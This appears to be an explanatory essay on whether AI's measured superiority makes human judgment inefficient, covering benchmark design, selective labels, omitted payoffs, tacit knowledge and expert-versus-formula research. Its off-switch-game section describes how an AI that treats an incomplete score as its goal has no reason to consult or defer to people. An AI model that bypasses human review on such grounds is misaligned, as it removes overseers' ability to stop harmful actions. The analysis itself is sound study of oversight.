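# When measured AI superiority makes human judgment look inefficient

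## How AI and human decision-makers are compared

Organisations that consider replacing human judgment with artificial intelligence usually start by comparing an AI system with people on the same task. The results are graded by a fixed measure, such as a benchmark score, an accuracy rate or a cost per case. When the AI scores higher and costs less, the organisation may go further and conclude that the human step is waste and should be removed.

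Critics of the conclusion that human judgment is inefficient argue that scores leave out much of what people contribute. Defenders reply that AI's measured advantage is real and that keeping people in their roles has drawbacks too. Others would measure what the scores omit before anyone loses a role.

None of these positions depends on AI being weak. In late 2025, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) compared models with experienced professionals from 44 occupations on tasks based on the professionals' real work. Expert graders who saw unlabelled outputs rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human in 47.6% of comparisons, and several generations of models have followed it. In a more recent and much narrower test, reported in *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, draft 140 briefs, each with nine figures on three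 companies' quarterly results. The companies had filed those results after the model's training data ended. None of the drafts contained an error, which puts the error rate below about 2% at 95% confidence. Lijo also planted wrong figures in other drafts, and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all of them whenever it looked up every line. On a sample of 20 clean drafts, the same checking corrected nothing, and drafting plus checking cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the job alone. The checker was also an AI, but the example shows that a review step can be wasteful.

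### What "inefficient" can mean

Calling a person inefficient can mean that she makes more errors, costs more, or takes longer. A manager can easily slide from one of these complaints to another, but evidence for one doesn't always support the others. Lijo re-analyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in its use finished in 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for those without it. Measured by time, the unaided consultants were less efficient, but they gave the right answer 84.5% of the time, against 60.0% for those with GPT-4 and training.

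Lijo combines the two measures by dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors per task, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. For the consultants, this is 11.5 minutes divided by 0.245, or about 47 minutes. The tool saved time overall on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. The measure is useful because readers can compare it with their own estimate of the time lost to an error.

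A lower score also doesn't show that a person adds nothing. Suppose an AI classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly and a person 80. If her 20 errors include all ten of the AI's, she can correct none of them. If she is right on all ten, the pair could in principle reach 100. This would be complementarity, where human and algorithm together do better than either alone. To achieve it, she would have to know when to override the AI's recommendation, because if she did so every time they disagreed, the pair would score only her own 80. A ranking of the two therefore can't settle what an organisation loses by removing the lower scorer, since that depends on which cases each gets wrong and whether anyone can tell in time.

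### Five choices that can change the winner

The design of a comparison can decide its result. In an invented example, an insurer tests an AI against a claims examiner on 900 routine travel claims. The AI decides 873 correctly and the examiner 846. A claim costs €1 to process by AI and €20 by hand. Each row below changes only one design choice.

| Choice | Change to the test | New result |
|---|---|---|
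| Which cases count | Add 100 unusual claims, of which the AI gets 60 right and the examiner 90 | AI 933 correct, examiner 936 |
| What each side receives | Let the examiner telephone the hospital as she does at work, which lifts her to 882 | AI 873 correct, examiner 882 |
| What counts as correct | Replace the supervisor's verdicts with an audit, which reverses 40 verdicts that the AI had matched and the examiner had not | AI 833 correct, examiner 886 |
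| How errors weigh | Count a wrongful refusal as five wrongful payments (the AI made 20 refusals and 7 payments in error, the examiner 10 and 44) | AI 107 penalty points, examiner 94 |
| Which costs count | Have staff check every AI decision for €14 and redo 30% of them for €20 | AI €21 a claim, examiner €20 |

An evaluator could just as easily pick cases, inputs or weights that flatter the examiner. All five choices come up in real studies.

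Patwardhan and colleagues limited GDPval to work that people can do on a computer and excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. The models did best on tasks that took under two hours and did worse as tasks grew longer. The results therefore apply better to a firm whose staff mostly write short, self-contained documents than to one whose staff mostly negotiate.

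It is easy to overlook the work someone did to prepare a test's inputs, because the AI and the human usually receive the same file, which looks fair. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Finding that context is often part of a person's job.

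GDPval's expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When the team showed more experts a set of outputs on which GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's version in about 23% of the new ratings. These figures reflect disagreement about quality, which is separate from any mistakes in an answer key. A deeper difficulty arises when a decision applies a norm. *Judging facts, judging norms* gives the example of courts that use a factual prediction, whether a defendant will reoffend, to reach judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. A system can make that prediction correctly without addressing what the person deserves.

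*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) defines a decision-maker's loss as the share of false negatives plus ℓ times the share of false positives, where ℓ is the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative. Its method finds the values of ℓ for which the data favour the human, those for which they favour the AI, and those for which the result is inconclusive. For the insurer, where false positives are wrongful refusals, the examiner has the lower loss when ℓ is above 3.7.

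Who sets ℓ matters, because the two errors can hurt different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender. An unpaid loan costs the lender money, while refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses will rank its loan officers and its software differently from one that also counts applicants' losses. Rare disasters make this problem worse. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer, and the study's cost estimates don't include the cost of such mistakes.

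The choice of costs produces the largest swings. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, as Lijo quotes it, said that models can do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". That compares the time a model takes to produce an output with the time an expert takes to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens when an expert reviews the output and redoes the task if it falls short. The expected time is then

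M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time for the whole task, and w the share of cases in which graders preferred the model's output. For GPT-5 that comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, about 360 minutes, against 404 for the unaided expert. The speed-up shrinks from 90 times to 1.12 times. For the older GPT-4o it shrinks from 327 times to 0.87, so an expert who tried the model first would finish later than one who ignored it.

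The formula probably understates how much time the models save. It assumes that every rejected draft needs a full redo, and it leaves out the time normally spent reviewing human work. Lijo drops the first assumption and lets the extra work on a failed draft range from none to a full redo, which gives a speedup of 1.12 to about 3.6 times. Review alone takes 109 minutes, so better drafts can't raise the speedup much further while an expert reads every one.

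These numbers cannot by themselves justify keeping the human step, because the review that reduces the speed-up is the human step. A firm that abolishes it regains the 90-fold speed-up but also lets through whatever errors the reviewer would have stopped, so the argument depends on how many of those there are and how much harm they do. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a tolerable level q, an organisation needs about 3/q checked drafts without a single error, according to Lijo's rule of thumb. For a limit of 1%, it needs roughly 300 error-free drafts of the same kind of work.

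### Selective labels and private information

Unlike in the examples so far, often nobody can find out which decisions were right, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The standard example is a bail judge, who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can learn whether he would miss his hearing or commit a new offence only if she releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for the cases in which the earlier decision-maker acted in a certain way.

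A hypothetical example shows how missing outcomes can make a comparison inconclusive. A judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court. An algorithm would also release 70, made up of 50 people the judge released and 20 she detained. Of the 50, 5 missed court. Nobody knows how many of the other 20 would have, because they were detained. The algorithm's total could therefore be anything from 5 to 25, which could make it much better or much worse than the judge. Outcomes are missing only for people the algorithm would release and the judge detained. When the algorithm would detain someone the judge released, the outcome is on record.

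The result depends on how many of the 20 would have missed court if released. One could estimate this from released defendants with similar files, one in five of whom missed court. That would add 4 failures, for a total of 9 and a clear win for the algorithm. But the judge may have detained those 20 for reasons that the file doesn't contain, such as something a relative told the court. If 12 of them would have missed court, the algorithm's total is 17 and it loses. Facts that the human can see and the algorithm doesn't receive are called private information. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) contrasts the algorithm's "longer" dataset, which covers far more past cases, with the human's "wider" one, which may include more about the current case.

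Researchers have partial remedies for missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues start from a lenient judge's caseload and let the algorithm pick additional people to detain until it matches a stricter judge's release rate. Everyone the algorithm would still release was actually released, so no outcome is missing. The comparison is fair if both judges had similar cases, for example because the court assigns cases more or less at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomise whether a judge sees the AI's recommendation, then calculate the best and worst results the AI could have had on its own. Results from bail studies using such methods are mixed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports large simulated gains from an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues find that a different risk score, used alone, tends to do worse than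 the judge.

The problem of missing outcomes remains open. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels (2026)* still gives only a range of possible answers when the judge may have acted on unrecorded facts. It reaches a single answer only by assuming, in effect, that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing. Anyone who claims that people know things the algorithm does not is disputing that assumption.

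### Proxies, omitted payoffs and Goodhart's law

Even complete records may record the wrong thing. They may contain only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal, as a supervisor's verdict stands in for the correct settlement of a claim. The choice of proxy can by itself cause harm. *Ground(less) Truth (2023)* cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues in which choosing a poor outcome to predict led to racial disparities in access to health resources.

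An omitted payoff is a goal that the decision-maker rightly pursues but the score doesn't count. Ludwig and Mullainathan illustrate it with bail and sentencing, which courts decide with the help of similar predictions. Bail is supposed to depend on the risk of flight and the risk to public safety, so a risk prediction covers most of what the judge should weigh. Sentencing also depends on culpability, remorse and society's sense of what the offender deserves, so a prediction of reoffending covers only part of what matters. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against declaring an algorithm better because it does better on one dimension. This doesn't mean that people should be presumed better, since an algorithm can also turn out ahead on the omitted goals once somebody measures them.

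Goodhart's law is commonly summarized as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a closely related claim, now known as Campbell's law, in versions that go back to 1969. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. His example was school testing, where scores can provide some information about a school that teaches normally, but much less about one that teaches to the test.

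A score can rank people and AI fairly in a trial but stop doing so once jobs and contracts depend on it. If the insurer pays its software supplier based on how often the system agrees with the supervisor, the supplier will tune the system to agree, even on the 40 claims that the supervisor got wrong.

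## The case that scores leave out what people contribute

In the invented insurance test, an audit of the supervisor's verdicts reversed the result. Critics of replacing people with AI argue from cases like this that people often contribute things that a score doesn't measure.

Their argument starts from a simple sum. The total value of a way of deciding cases is its scored value, S, plus its unscored value, U, which covers the omitted payoffs. People's overall advantage over an AI system is then

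(S of people − S of AI) + (U of people − U of AI)

A benchmark measures only the first bracket. If the AI leads by 40 points in that bracket, people are still ahead overall if they lead by more than 40 in the second. Testing more cases makes the first number more precise but gives no information about the second.

It is often fair to guess that a person who scores well will be good at the rest of a job too, and employers who hire on test results have long experience of how those results relate to qualities such as tact or honesty. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly released AI system, which may be excellent at the scored part of a job and poor at the rest.

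*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hiring system that predicts how many sales each applicant will close, as a proxy for job performance. That number leaves out politeness to customers and getting along with colleagues. A firm that hires on it may lose sales in the long run even though each new employee sells well. Predicting individual sales more accurately would not solve this.

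### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases to decide. The AI would make 80 scored errors and people would make 120, and each error is a loss of 1 unit. Suppose also that 20 of the cases involve a harm the score omits, such as a refusal that leaves a sick claimant without treatment, and that each of these harms is a loss of 30 units. The AI misses all 20, while people catch half of them. Human labour costs 0.2 units a case, and the AI's running costs are negligible.

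| Loss in units | AI | People, before labour | People, with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored errors | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Unscored harm | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Labour | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 420 | 620 |

People make 50% more scored errors than the AI and cost more, yet the organisation does better with them. To break even, they have to make up for 240 units, 40 for their 40 extra errors and 200 for their labour. Eight catches worth 30 units each are enough, which is a catch rate of 40%.

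The result depends on invented numbers for how many cases carry the unscored harm, how bad it is and how often people catch it, and the score includes none of these. If each harm is 1 unit instead of 30, the AI loses 100 units and people lose 130 even before labour is counted. With labour included and half the harms caught, people come out ahead only if each harm exceeds 24 units. Even at 30 units, they come out behind if 15 cases carry the harm instead of 20. A pilot might not reveal these figures either. In a random sample of 100 cases, an evaluator would find two harmful ones on average, and roughly one time in eight she would find none.

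A combination might do better than either people or the AI alone. If the AI decided every case and people checked only for the unscored harm, with the same labour cost and catch rate, the loss would be 80 + 300 + 200, or 580 units. The example therefore supports, at most, keeping what people contribute, which may not require them to make every decision.

Critics point to three contributions in particular: tacit value information, accountability, and noticing that the metric is wrong.

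### Knowledge that people have not written down

Tacit value information is knowledge of what matters in a case, which a person uses but has not written down. The idea draws on the work of Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. Most people can recognise an acquaintance at a glance, although their description of that person would usually fit millions of others. Polanyi thought that medical diagnosis works similarly. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student can use the list only after practising at the bedside under a teacher's guidance.

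A claims examiner may be in the same position when she senses that the writer of a confused letter is frightened rather than dishonest. If she can't say what she is responding to, nobody can add it to the scoring rule.

Polanyi's examples concern skill and recognition, so applying them to values takes a further step. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives a reason to take it by comparing contracts between people to an AI system's reward function, the numerical objective that developers train it to maximise. Contracts usually leave things out, and culture and law fill the gaps with unwritten terms. Reward functions leave things out too. An employee whose manager tells her to reduce the cost of claims understands that she should not do it by deliberately losing claimants' paperwork. For a system that receives only the cost figure, nothing rules this out unless someone builds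 that limit in.

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about facts that only people on the spot know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning and stressed the importance of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek argued that such knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because whoever compiles them has to treat things as alike when they differ in location, quality and other details. A particular decision may depend on those details. Details are lost in the same way when an organisation reduces a case to the fields of a form and gives the form to an AI. Hayek also thought that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends, which brings his argument close to tacit value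 information.

Neither writer shows that people must make the decisions. Hayek accepted that the "man on the spot" also needs information from elsewhere, and he admired prices because a single number can condense what many people know. He also wrote that local knowledge is useful only if its holder makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. An AI system could get that cooperation by consulting the right person.

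Polanyi accepted that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit, as when a study of a worker's movements identifies parts of a skill. The medical student in his example learns from supervised practice what no textbook could fully tell her. Software has since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down how people do it. An expert's inability to explain her judgment is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't learn to reproduce it.

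Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply directly to Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that powerful AI can codify local knowledge that was previously tacit and inseparable from the person who held it, and can process far more of it in one place. They predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralised decisions. If they are right, people's advantage will shrink wherever organisations record enough of what their staff know. It should last longest where the important fact is new, such as something said in a conversation this morning that nobody has entered into a system.

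### Someone who must answer for the decision

A person who decides a case can also explain her reasons, listen to an objection and change her mind. An accuracy score measures none of this. Two systems can make the same number of mistakes even if wrongly refused applicants get the decision corrected within a week under one and never learn why they were refused under the other.

Wang and colleagues examine this problem in predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that people affected by such decisions should receive an explanation, have access to their data and details of the model, and have a practical way to get mistakes reviewed and corrected. Providing all of that takes staff, so the organisation gives up part of the saving that led it to automate.

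Wang and colleagues selected eight of 47 potential examples of predictive optimization for close study, including systems for bail, hiring, credit and child protection. None seemed to give people a satisfactory way to contest decisions. To show the harm this can cause, they cite the Dutch welfare scandal. An automated system contributed to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents, and the government eventually resigned.

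This evidence supports a right of appeal more clearly than it supports having humans make the decisions. An official whose decisions nobody can challenge isn't accountable either, and an organisation could let an AI decide first and have people hear the appeals. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. They mainly demand that developers justify these systems before anyone uses them, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. Few of the alternatives they suggest would return the decision to one person's discretion. Their suggestions include simpler models that people can inspect, fixed eligibility categories, and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

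### Noticing that the metric is wrong

People who work with individual cases may also notice that the organisation is measuring the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted which patients would have to return to hospital. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others, which was true only because hospitals more often placed them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could do without intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients well.

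Testing the algorithm against the same hospital's records would not have exposed the problem, because the records matched its prediction. A doctor who knew why asthma patients did well could have spotted it at once. Her knowledge would also have helped in more than one case. In the worked example, people catch 10 of the 20 unscored harms and save 300 units. If one of them also reports the pattern, and the organisation changes the AI to avoid all 20, the saving doubles to 600 units in every later batch of the same kind.

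However, reporting the pattern removes one reason for keeping her. The AI can then avoid that harm without her, and her value depends on what else nobody has noticed yet.

Staff judgments may also share the measure's flaw. Wang and colleagues note that bail algorithms usually predict arrests or crime reports, because developers can't observe crime itself. Arrest records are likely to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants, since the police watch some communities more closely than others. A judge who reads the same records could easily overestimate that risk too.

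### The value of asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine has reason to let people switch it off. We can use the same model to work out how much it is worth to consult a person when she understands the goal better than the AI does.

In the game, a robot must decide whether to take an action. Its goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to her. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

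Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average. A human with perfect judgment would approve the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so asking her first yields 0.8 × 10, or 8 on average. The gain of 6 is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the human always judges correctly and asking is free, the robot never does worse by asking, and it does better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

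Real judges make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking yields

8(1 − e) − 6e = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 6/14, or about 43%. She can be wrong two times in five and still be worth asking, because each harm she stops is three times as large as each benefit she blocks. If she approves everything, asking yields 2, the same as acting at once, no matter how much she knows.

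The judge's time also counts. If we subtract 4 units for each question, a perfect judge is still worth asking, since 8 − 4 is more than 2. A judge who errs 20% of the time is not, since 5.2 − 4 is only 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an extreme example of a judge not worth consulting, a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear, to drive safely to preschool, and the child is in no position to decide whether to stop it.

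The model also helps to explain why a useful reviewer can look inefficient. Suppose the organisation's score records +10 for every completed action and leaves out the harm. Acting at once then scores 10, while asking a perfect judge scores 8, because she blocks one action in five. She appears to reduce value by 2 units per action when she actually adds 6. An AI system that takes this score for the goal has no reason to ask her, and optimising it further on the same score won't give it one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the human might choose wrongly. They also warn that a robot too unsure of the goal becomes ineffective, which limits how much adding doubt can help.

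#### When the human knows something extra

Asking a human helps an AI only if she has information the AI lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI that already observes everything the human observes can do as well as possible without ever consulting her. Researchers have to test whether people have such information in practice.

When an AI assistant and its user each know something the other doesn't, the best policy may be for the assistant to ask about only some actions. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of her operating system, but only she knows which version she has. Old code merely fails on the new system, while new code crashes the computer on the old one. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant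 always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. A rule that sends every case to a human can therefore waste some of the value of that person's knowledge.

The benefit of asking can also be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her answer. With these numbers, mishearing just over 1% of the time is enough to make asking the worse choice. The judge in the earlier example could be wrong 43% of the time and still be worth consulting, because a bad action there did so much damage. Most of the case for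 consulting people rests on uncommon but severe harms like that one.

#### How well current systems ask

AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 software and database tasks and made each one incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory in three to five places. One task required a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it provided a missing detail only when a question addressed it.

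Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the details, and 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing ones. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The three other models that Trinh and colleagues tested also did far worse in both areas when they had to ask. Ordinary benchmarks rarely expose this weakness because they either supply every detail or give a lucky guess the same credit as a well-chosen question.

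The size of the drop partly reflects the researchers' choice of tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the results don't show how often ordinary work contains such gaps. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the test. Trinh and colleagues found that training a smaller model to ask better questions also raised its success rate, and the gains carried over from one type of task to the other. AI systems may therefore be able to learn when to consult a person, even if they still need the person's answer.

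More questions would put more pressure on the people who answer them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human's limited attention. An agent that has finished its other work should use the number of failed searches for a missing fact to decide whether to keep searching or ask the human. When agents have more work they can do without an answer, it can be better for them to ask sooner, which increases the demand on the human.

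### What the argument assumes

The argument that scores leave out what people contribute assumes that the omitted value is large and that people supply it. Writing total value as the sum of scored and unscored value proves neither assumption. In the worked example, both the 30-unit harm and the 50% catch rate are invented. Polanyi and Hayek explain why people might know things that no score contains, but they don't measure how much that knowledge improves decisions. Wang and colleagues document serious faults in predictive systems without measuring how much better people serve the goals those systems leave out. "The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the human has some grasp of the goal.

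People can also do harm that a score doesn't count, for example through favouritism or prejudice. Suppose the staff in the worked example treat three other claimants unfairly, adding 30 units of loss for each, and the AI does not. The staff's total loss rises from 620 units to 710, and the AI again has the lower loss, at 680.

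## The case that the measured advantage is real

In the last example, the organisation lost 90 units because its staff treated three claimants unfairly, and no score recorded the loss. People who take AI's measured lead at face value expect to find a lot of harm like this in human decisions. They can also cite evidence that goes back much further than today's benchmarks. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the experts have rarely won.

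### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 early comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in her head, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table turns the evidence into a forecast. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study Meehl reviewed, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

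The formulas were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and earlier offences, were for or against each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after interviewing the students and reading their test results and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record did about as well for women and better for men.

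Grove later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. "Clearly" here means a gap about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

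Nearly half of the studies were therefore ties. Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula because using a formula usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The ties look worse for the experts because in most of the studies they had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The experts' experience and training made little or no difference to the result, and the eight studies they won had no obvious feature in common.

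The usual explanation is that people are good at gathering information and poor at combining it, which Kuncel (2013) describes as a consistent finding of earlier reviews. In a 1941 study, Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own ratings. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%. The psychiatrists' ratings evidently contained useful information, but the staff combined it poorly in their overall predictions.

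The finding therefore supports taking the final step away from people more than it supports removing them from the whole process. The philosophers Bishop and Trout write that experts would sometimes do better to have a smart eight-year-old apply a formula to their cases, and then accept the child's answer. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who cite Meehl's book and a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, suggest that machine learning and larger datasets may have increased the formulas' advantage over people.

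### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. She should obviously ignore the equation, because she has the simplest kind of private information, a relevant fact that the equation doesn't include.

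Meehl thought that experts see "broken legs", exceptions that justify overriding a formula, far too often, and Grove and Meehl support this with arithmetic. When an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the expert were usually right in those cases, she would beat the formula overall. The studies show that experts usually don't, so their departures from the formula can't be right more often than wrong. In the studies where experts and formulas were equally accurate, those departures were right about half the time.

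This covers all disagreements together, and human judgment may do much better in some kinds than in others. In an invented example, a counsellor and a formula each predict whether 1,000 students will finish their first year. The formula is right about 700. They disagree on 200 students, and the formula is right about 120 of these and the counsellor about 80, so her total is 660. But 20 of the 200 are broken legs, such as a student who has just accepted a job abroad, and she is right about 18 of them. In the other 180 disagreements, she has mostly weighed the same facts less well, and she is right about only 62. If she overrode the formula only in the 20 broken-leg cases, she would correct 18 of its predictions and spoil 2, for a total of 716.

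Grove and Meehl raise this possibility themselves. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it, though researchers have since examined judges' overrides directly. They advised setting a high bar for overrides. Anyone can confirm that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows how a cast affects a person's plans, but a parole board that believes a prisoner has had a change of heart can't be sure that he has, or how it would affect his behaviour. Grove and Meehl think people lower the bar because they remember the mistakes that an override would have prevented and forget the ones it would have caused.

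### The same case, decided differently

Experts do worse partly because they apply their own judgment inconsistently. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this noise, a term they take from a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. It includes disagreement between people on similar cases and variation in one person's decisions from day to day. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a pretrial release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Eren and Mocan found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, and that the effect was larger for judges who had studied at the university.

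Noise is easy to miss because it can cancel out in an average. Statisticians split the mean squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose two examiners value the same €1,000 loss at €800 and €1,200. Their average is right, so bias is 0, but noise is 200 and the mean squared error is 40,000. Software that always paid €200 too little would have the same mean squared error with no noise. A manager who looked only at average payouts would notice the software's errors but not the examiners'.

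A fixed formula removes noise completely, since the same inputs always give the same output. Aegisdottir (2006) describes the statistical method as potentially 100% reproducible. This doesn't necessarily apply to language models, which can give different answers to the same question and may react to small changes in wording. An organisation would have to run each case several times to find out how noisy its system is.

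Some of the variation among judges may also reflect different values. A lenient judge and a strict one may agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, and therefore about ℓ, the weight of one kind of error relative to the other. Whether a court should allow that kind of variation is debatable, but nobody would defend a longer sentence because of a football result.

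### Managers who overrule a hiring test

More recently, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined whether managers overrule a score for good reasons. It studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but still let managers hire against the test's recommendation. A news report on an early version, *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers* (2015), described a dataset of 300,000 hires and a 15% increase in how long workers stayed.

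Hoffman and colleagues found that, given similar pools of applicants, the more often managers appeared to hire against the test, the worse their hires were on average, measured by how long they stayed in the job. If managers had overruled the test because they saw something valuable in an applicant, those who did so more often should have ended up with workers at least as good. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more.

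Ludwig and Mullainathan's account of what they call the override problem helps explain how this can happen. A judge may have information that would change the algorithm's prediction if the algorithm had it too. But she may also draw the wrong conclusion from real information, in which case the algorithm does better with less information. An interviewer who sees that an applicant is nervous has learned something, but she may still be wrong about what it means for his work.

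The hiring result is an average, so some individual overrides may have been right. It also depends on length of service as the measure of a good hire. A manager who chose a candidate who was kinder to customers over one likely to stay longer would look mistaken in these data, even if the firm was happy with her choice.

### Predicting who will reoffend

A prominent 2018 study by Dressel and Farid seemed for a while to contradict the older literature. They reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, with 62% accuracy compared with 65% for COMPAS. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then changed the conditions. Their 645 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real offenders and estimated the chance that each would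 reoffend. Some participants were told after every answer whether they had been right.

The table compares the participants with an existing risk tool and with a simple statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted. In the last two rows, the participants, the tool and the model all had ten extra facts about each offender, such as employment and drug use.

| What the researchers measured | People | Existing tool | New model |
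|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on any rearrest (48% of cases), with feedback | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Accuracy on violent rearrest (11% of cases), with feedback | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy on violent rearrest, without feedback | 60% | 89% | 89% |
| Share of reoffenders ranked in the riskier half (9% reoffended), without feedback | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders ranked in the riskier half (29% reoffended), without feedback | 57% | 62% | 66% |

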